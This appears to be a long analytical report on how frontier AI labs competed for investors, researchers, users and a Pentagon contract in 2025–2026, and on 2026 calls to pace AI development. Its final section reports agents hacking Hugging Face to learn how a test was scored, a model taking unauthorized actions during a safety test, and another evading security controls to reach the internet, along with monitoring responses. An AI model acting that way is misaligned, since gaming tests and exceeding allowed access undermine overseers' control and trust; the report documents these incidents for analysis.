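In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with a public benefit could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but warned that the details of the filing could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. Anthropic (2026) expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each and sold them for $83, so the offering showed no obvious discount. Demand was clearly strong, though the shares might have sold for more with ordinary voting rights.

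### How liability makes claims costlier

Anthropic's warnings about extinction used to carry little risk for the company. A commentary by The State of AI argues that they even helped it stand out as the careful lab, but that the filing attached legal liability to them.

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the company's filing misstated an important fact or left out one needed to avoid misleading them, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offer price, so in theory a disastrous misstatement could cost Anthropic roughly everything it raised. Investors in a private round can also sue for fraud, but they generally have to show that the lab deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

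However, the law discourages some claims much more than others. A company risks a lawsuit if it hides a danger but hardly ever if it exaggerates one, so its lawyers add every warning they can think of. Ninety-four pages of risks are therefore weaker evidence of candor than they seem. Figures for revenue and commitments are more informative, because inflating them would be legally risky.

An investor who sues over a forecast usually has to show that the company did not believe it or concealed facts that undercut it. A 1995 law also protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes forecasts made in an IPO. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in its prospectus than it has now. Securities law also limited how it could advertise the sale. In its first notice, published in June under a rule for such announcements,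 Anthropic (2026) said only that it had submitted a draft prospectus and had not yet set a price.

Anthropic did strengthen one claim while it was preparing the sale. On November 2 it added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, and eight days later it told regulators that it had met it. For investors, this is both a risk and a reason to buy. But a company that left out such a development could be sued, and Anthropic did not present the change as a response to any rival. The duty to disclose explains the timing at least as well as a wish to attract investors does.

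### Investors who back caution

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It reportedly raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025, still without a product or revenue, it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by Greenoaks.

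Investors will evidently fund a lab that promises not to rush products to market. It is less clear whether they were paying for caution, because they were also backing Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's most successful researchers. Safe Superintelligence's promise to build superintelligence is also about as large a claim as a lab can make. In November 2025, Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the plan to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first might change. Anthropic, which was already selling powerful models, raised more than 20 times as much in its May 2026 round as Safe Superintelligence had in its two rounds together.

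A more direct test of how investors respond to restraint came on November 30, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had gone public only 11 days before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares at first jumped on the news. But a single day's price is a noisy measure, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic's models were unusually powerful.

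### The autumn share falls

Technology shares fell in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's offering. In the simple contest model, a smaller prize reduces effort in proportion, so if investors had 20% less to offer, two equal labs would each put in 20 units of effort instead of 25. Labs might then make fewer claims, but a lab that is short of money could promise more.

Neither change is visible. After the sell-off, Anthropic was still telling investors to expect a price at the high end of its range or above (The Business Times, *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*, 2026). On the first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed 17% above the offer price while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic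 shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Money had become scarcer for many technology companies but not for Anthropic, so the episode is weak evidence of how a lab talks when investors lose interest.

### The four questions

The labs appeal to some of the same investors. Greenoaks helped lead rounds for both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Axios expected investors to compare Anthropic's offering directly with OpenAI's. Anthropic also appealed to the general public by setting aside up to 20% of its shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), who are probably less able than a venture capital firm to judge a claim about future AI.

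There is no good evidence that one lab's forecast prompted a bolder one from a rival. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists shifts in what lab leaders have said, including some towards smaller claims about AI's power. For example, it contrasts Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that AI would change the world less than people think. Though more modest, the later view may have reassured investors more.

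The leaders' forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, but those in the table did not grow steadily. ControlAI has a stronger example of escalation from before 2025. It accuses Anthropic of saying it would not advance the state of the art and then advertising Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a model that "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If the first statement was a promise, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment and made a larger claim in the same announcement, though it was competing for customers as well as investors.

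Investors rewarded the labs, but it is hard to attribute this to the labs' forecasts because revenue was growing faster than valuations. The effect of forecasts would be easier to see at a lab with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. Its reported valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, when investors had little to judge it by except its founders' reputations and plans.

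## Competing for researchers: pay offers and safety reputations

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired Daniel Gross, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a few months after investors valued that company at $32 billion. Gross was one of many people who left other labs for Meta that summer. Few people have experience building frontier models, so labs often hire from one another.

### Meta's recruiting drive

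Meta fell behind with its Llama 4 models in April. In June it began staffing a new group to work on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses the human brain. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the start-up Scale AI to bring in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team.

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from a rival, Sam Altman of OpenAI. Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* reports that he made the claim on his brother's podcast and said that so far "none of our best people" had accepted. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed the claim to employees. He said Meta had offered some people $100 million, but as total compensation, not as a signing bonus.

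Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, also denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. The Decoder suggests Altman may have been trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing it to offer more. The large figure also made the people who stayed at OpenAI look committed to the company.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million | Altman's assertion, which Meta denied |
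| Total pay of $100 million for some hires | Bosworth's account to Meta employees |
| More than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led work on foundation models at Apple | Press reports |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Press reports |

Ordinary pay was far lower. Fortune (2025) put the median for research scientists at Meta at around $400,000 a year, so the hiring drive raised pay most for a small group. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that some offers also covered the stock people gave up by leaving their old employer.

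Altman's claim that OpenAI was keeping its best people soon looked doubtful. By the end of June, Meta had hired Beyer and his two colleagues, and Fortune (2025) named four more OpenAI researchers who had signed on: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Zhao later became Meta's chief scientist for AI. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Meta had hired about 20 senior researchers in total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

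OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to Meta's offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, promised in a leaked memo to "recalibrate" pay, which suggests that OpenAI expected to spend more to keep its staff. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said Anthropic would not match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

### Pay and movement in 2026

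Evidence of what labs pay had improved by late 2026, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter, or about $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, so it does not show what a researcher earns.

High pay did not always keep people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Kabir adds that a researcher with a Meta package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left that September, after one year.

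Google also lost people it had worked hard to hire or keep. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI on June 18, 2026. Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back less than two years earlier, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. On June 19, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

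Chinese labs compete for researchers in the same way, but offer less money. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports top packages of 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent.

### Why higher pay need not weaken safety

Hiring works more like an auction than the contest model, because a lab pays a salary only to people who accept. If a researcher is worth $50 million to one lab and $30 million to another, the first can hire them by offering slightly more than $30 million. The bidding moves money from the lab to the researcher, and neither lab has to shorten a safety test or drop a safety commitment.

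A rich lab can also afford to compete on both pay and safety. Anthropic's staff costs were about a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter. Doubling everyone's pay for a year would cost it about $7 billion, roughly a twentieth of the cash it held before its share offering. Its computing commitments are much more likely than pay to make a delay unaffordable.

Pay can still affect safety indirectly, because labs pay partly in stock, which could lose value if development were delayed. Anthropic has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, quotes a candidate who admitted to the interviewers that this would not make them happy. Other candidates may be less frank, since some spend more than $4,000 on interview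 coaching and they can say they would accept the loss without committing to anything.

Fortune (2026) reports that younger labs struggle to match the cash that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and that the younger labs' stock may look riskier. They have to attract people with something else, such as research freedom, a bolder goal or a reputation for caution.

### Amodei's race to the top

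Amodei believes that competition for researchers can make the whole industry more careful. He says that when recruits cite a responsible practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, the companies they turned down take an interest in it.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the mechanism works best for a leading lab, which has more influence over the others, but concedes that such a lab also speeds up the field. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a way to counter it.

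Researchers' preferences could plausibly lead labs to copy each other's safety practices. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each accept $200,000 less a year to work at a lab that follows a particular practice. A rival that adopted it could save up to $200 million a year on pay, so it should do so if the practice costs less than that. This would favor cheap practices, such as publishing a safety report, over long delays. A three-month delay might cost Anthropic $5.4 billion in sales, about three times what it spends on all its staff in a quarter. Researchers could make such a delay worthwhile only if losing them would cost the lab much more than it pays them, which is possible for the few who are hardest to replace.

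The reasons recruits give are also weak evidence of why they moved. Their new chief executive has asked them to name a responsible practice, and it sounds better to say they chose a lab for its principles than for its stock. A rival may take an interest in such a practice and still not adopt it.

Amodei does not say what X was. Confirming his account would require a named practice, recruits who cited it as their reason for turning down a rival, and evidence that the rival adopted it because of them. The safety frameworks that spread after 2023 could be an example, but their dates alone can't show that recruits influenced their adoption. Without a documented case, the mechanism remains a claim by an executive whose company benefits from a reputation for caution.

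The closest outside support concerns people already working at a lab. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI investor says that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

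OpenAI says the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drives its policy positions. Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they saw as inevitable. Researchers were therefore probably one influence among several. The episode is still the best sign that researchers can push a lab toward restraint, although it changed OpenAI's politics more clearly than its safety practices.

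### Which labs gained researchers

If researchers reward caution, labs with a reputation for it should find it easier to hire and keep them. Anthropic does well at both, but the figures come from companies with something to promote. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used its hiring report to showcase its own talent-tracking platform. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis that Zeki Data, a British data company, gave exclusively to Fortune.

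| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of employees hired over the previous two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| Technical staff hired for each one who left (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | 3 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there, year to August 2026 (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | 21% | |

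Fortune (2025) also reports SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If these ratios compare the number of moves in each direction, they partly reflect the labs' sizes, because a larger lab has more people who can leave.

Zeki's ratios are also higher for labs that grow fast. If two labs of the same size each lose 50 people in a year, and one hires 1,100 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although they are equally good at keeping staff. Anthropic's technical workforce has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for DeepMind, so some of the gap in the table comes from hiring alone.

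SignalFire's results depended on the measure it used. In August 2025, three months after praising Anthropic's retention, it rated Meta best overall. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI were so small and young that their retention was hard to assess.

Even if Anthropic retains staff better, safety may not be the reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, SignalFire credited Anthropic's tolerance of unconventional thinkers, the autonomy it gives researchers and its flexible working. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving for cash and for stock in labs about to go public, and because of low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Meta attracted nearly as many of those leaving as Anthropic did, which would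 be surprising if most of them wanted the most cautious lab.

DeepMind may have lost researchers by becoming less open. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some of them, to stop rivals from benefiting. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. Zeki thinks this made DeepMind less attractive to them, though its figures show only that the two changes coincided. If Zeki is right, restrictions that helped DeepMind compete for users also made it harder to compete for researchers.

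### Departures over safety

Some researchers have cited safety concerns as their reason for leaving a lab. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic that month. A race to the top requires moves like this, in which a lab with a better safety reputation gains a researcher from a rival.

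Anthropic has since faced the same criticism. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years there and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, in posts that 100 million people saw. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

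*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, citing competitive pressure as well as safety. Giving up the options made his stated concerns more credible. Several colleagues endorsed those concerns but stayed. They may have thought they could do more good inside the company, wanted to keep their stock, or had nowhere better to go, since a researcher who finds Anthropic too reckless has few more cautious frontier labs to choose from. This lack of alternatives limits how much pressure researchers can put on the lab that already has the best safety reputation.

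### The employees' statement

Researchers can also ask for restraint without resigning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that research.

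The signatories include senior people at rival labs, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mark Chen, who had tried to stop Meta from hiring away OpenAI's researchers, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers Meta hired. Support for restraint therefore extends well beyond Anthropic, and a lab could appeal to these people by being more careful, much as some armed groups won supporters through moderation.

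But an employee takes hardly any risk by signing something that the chief executive has also signed. The statement also makes no demands of the labs, so people could sign it while working at the one moving fastest. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that no individual actor was willing to do so. The statement and Gao's comment both describe a race to the bottom, which the signatories wanted a government to help end.

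The signatories also chose to take part, so they may not represent their colleagues. Zeki counted 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. Even if all the signatories were among them, they would make up less than 6% of the total, though others may have agreed without signing. The statement is good evidence that some researchers, including some of the most influential, favor restraint. It doesn't show that most do, or that many would change jobs or accept less pay for it.

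### How far the recruiting drive fits outbidding

Meta and its rivals were plainly competing for the same people, since researchers moved directly between them. The timing is also clearer than in the cases involving users, because Chen's memo explicitly responded to Meta's offers. Those offers worked, at least for a while.

However, the labs mainly escalated pay, and there is no sign that OpenAI weakened a safety commitment to keep its researchers. Meta did make a large claim by recruiting for "superintelligence", which may have attracted people who wanted to work on something historic. But it made enormous pay offers at the same time, so the claim's effect is impossible to isolate. Cash offers also leave researchers with less uncertainty, because two salaries are easier to compare than two promises about the future of AI.

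### What researchers can see

Employees know more than users or investors about how carefully their lab works, because they see how long tests take and whether managers act on the results. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's shorter testing, and about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, came from people who worked on them. Anthropic's employees also have some formal influence, because the company's share filing gives all of them except the co-founders a class of stock with votes on certain limited matters.

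A job candidate sees much less of a lab's practices than its employees do. Friends at other labs can help, and researchers change labs so often that they carry a lot of knowledge with them, but labs limit what employees may reveal. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Curi. Someone choosing between two labs may therefore have to rely on reputation, which depends on what each lab publishes. Amodei's mechanism has the same limitation, because recruits can reward only practices they have heard of. It gives a lab more reason to publish an impressive policy than to spend an extra month on tests that nobody outside will see.

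Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. A lab that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to care whether they approved of its safety practices.

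## The Pentagon contract dispute of 2026

Frontier labs also compete for government contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without two restrictions, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified work. The government punished Anthropic for refusing, but many users and some employees of rival labs supported the company.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

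Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users eventually allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

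That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, the day the company released its weaker safety policy. He called their concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, under a law meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

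Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each limit. He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

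At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, the official negotiating for the Pentagon emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

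### What each company's terms allow

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with an amendment it announced on March 2. The table compares them with Anthropic's position.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with the limits below |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where current law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (added March 2) |
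| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until AI is more reliable | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None where law or policy requires a person to approve them |
| Enforcement | Contract terms only | Contract terms, cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety filters and cleared OpenAI staff |

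OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker as written, because it prohibits only what law or Pentagon policy already rules out. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the limit could loosen. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording includes the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but no statement that later changes have no effect.

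OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only agreement does not permit. The cloud-only limit rules out a drone that carries the model on board, but it may not rule out a weapon that takes instructions from the cloud.

The first version of OpenAI's contract relied on existing law to limit surveillance, an approach Amodei had objected to. Axios reported that critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. The March 2 amendment prohibits surveillance with commercially acquired data, which was Amodei's main example. But it applies only to deliberate surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

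Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticizing a rival that had just replaced his company, and OpenAI has a reasonable answer. It accepted looser contract wording, but says it kept more technical control because it can run and update its own filters. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its limits technically.

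Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, yet the Pentagon accepted a contract that gives OpenAI's filters and staff a larger part in how the military uses OpenAI's models. One explanation is that officials objected less to a vendor having some control than to Anthropic publicly refusing their terms.

### How users responded

Claude reached first place on Apple's US download chart on February 28, up from 124th a month earlier. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before, and that one-star reviews of the app rose by 775%. Sensor Tower also estimated that Claude's daily US users grew by about 27% over three days.

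These percentages can make the shift in users seem larger than it was, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday, but over the weekend they were about 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip.

By mid-March ChatGPT was back in first place on the chart, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. Claude's gains in users lasted longer. Its share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to the April edition of *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from the analytics firm Apptopia. In June, Apptopia reported that Claude's daily US users had grown twelvefold since the start of the year, while ChatGPT's had fallen by 12%.

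The dispute can't explain all of this. Claude had been climbing since late January, around the time of its Super Bowl campaign, and in March Apptopia credited Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising. ChatGPT was also losing share before the dispute, mostly to Google's Gemini. Its share of daily US users fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month between August and February, and by about 3 in March.

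Few people seem to have switched from ChatGPT to Claude. In May about 66% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58% in January. Still, Claude's US downloads jumped on the day of the blacklisting and again the next day, which is good evidence that the dispute won it attention and some users. The jumps show that a lab can gain users by keeping a limit its rival has loosened, although the boycott did little visible damage to ChatGPT.

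### How employees at rival labs responded

Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

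Signing a legal brief in support of a competitor takes some commitment, but these employees were not necessarily defying their managers. OpenAI had said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. The briefs also defended Anthropic's right to disagree with the government, which people could support without sharing its views on weapons or wanting to work there. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of a reward than resignations or job applications would be.

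### The revenue at stake

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was $11.6 billion. If losing the contract had been the only penalty, refusing would have cost the company little.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the California court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

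Anthropic gave these estimates while asking a judge for protection. But Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused, so Amodei knew that refusing might cost the company much more than the contract. That made the refusal a more convincing signal of restraint than Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads.

### The court cases

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged those actions in separate courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the second law. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic then could not win Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

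On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's full rationale was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced his decision. Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

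Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

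The appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

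### Outbidding or a dominant buyer

The timing suggests that OpenAI outbid Anthropic. Both wanted to supply AI for classified work, but Anthropic insisted on limits, and OpenAI won the business by agreeing to its use for "all lawful purposes". *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI as replacing Anthropic on the deal.

But the Pentagon had fixed its terms seven weeks earlier and had pressed Anthropic to accept them since the fall. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions under that pressure. OpenAI knew what the Pentagon wanted and did not have to offer more. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, which a company trying to keep a rival out would have little reason to do. This evidence fits pressure from a dominant buyer better than outbidding among labs.

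A dominant buyer differs from a shared public in three ways. Unlike an unsure public, the Pentagon stated its requirements, so a lab that met them had nothing to gain by going further. A restrained group can survive with support from people who prefer restraint, but a single buyer can exclude a lab from a whole market. A government can also punish a lab through its other customers, as Hegseth tried to do, even when the government itself provides little of the lab's revenue.

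Competition still gave the Pentagon much of its power, because Hegseth could point to other vendors. Suppose two labs want a contract worth 100, and a lab that drops a limit loses goodwill worth 30. If both insist on the limit and the buyer accepts it, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. If only one drops the limit, it wins the contract and nets 70, while the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each can expect 20. Each lab does better by dropping the limit whatever the other does, which creates a race to the bottom.

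Users and employees can stop this race if a lab that drops the limit loses enough of their goodwill. In the example, neither lab would drop it if the lost goodwill were worth more than 50. If a government also imposed a penalty of 40 on any lab that refused to drop the limit, the lost goodwill would have to be worth more than 90.

The four questions have different answers for each audience.

| | Government | Users | Employees |
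|---|---|---|---|
| Did the labs court the same audience? | Yes, for classified work | Yes | Yes, since researchers move between labs |
| Did a rival move first? | No, the buyer did | Yes, Anthropic refused before OpenAI's deal | Yes, in the same order |
| Did the lab then raise a claim or cut a commitment? | OpenAI accepted looser wording, but there is no sign that it broke an earlier promise | OpenAI claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic's | OpenAI made the same claim |
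| Did the audience reward it? | Yes, with a contract, while punishing Anthropic | No, users favored Anthropic, at least briefly | No, some publicly supported Anthropic |

OpenAI told the public that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it had three red lines to Anthropic's two. Two days after the boycott began, OpenAI announced tighter limits on surveillance. It said it wanted to make its principles clear and did not mention the boycott. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that public pressure strengthened a contract whose basic terms the Pentagon had set.

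## Calls to slow AI development, June to December 2026

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic defended limits that a customer wanted removed. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and proposed slowing AI development itself. If their audiences reward caution, one lab's restraint should lead its rivals to match it, even when doing so requires large sacrifices.

### From an option to pause to real pauses

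On June 4, a little over three months after dropping its own promise to pause, Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development. Having the option would not commit anyone to using it, so Anthropic gave up very little by calling for it.

The first pauses in AI training followed accidents. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security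 Institute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review what had happened, and both blamed reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring results and can teach it to cheat. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

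Steven Adler, who had earlier disputed OpenAI's reading of its safety framework, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. OpenAI made another ad hoc decision in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

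### Amodei's September plan

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed a more regular system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but should not stop training them. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
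3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

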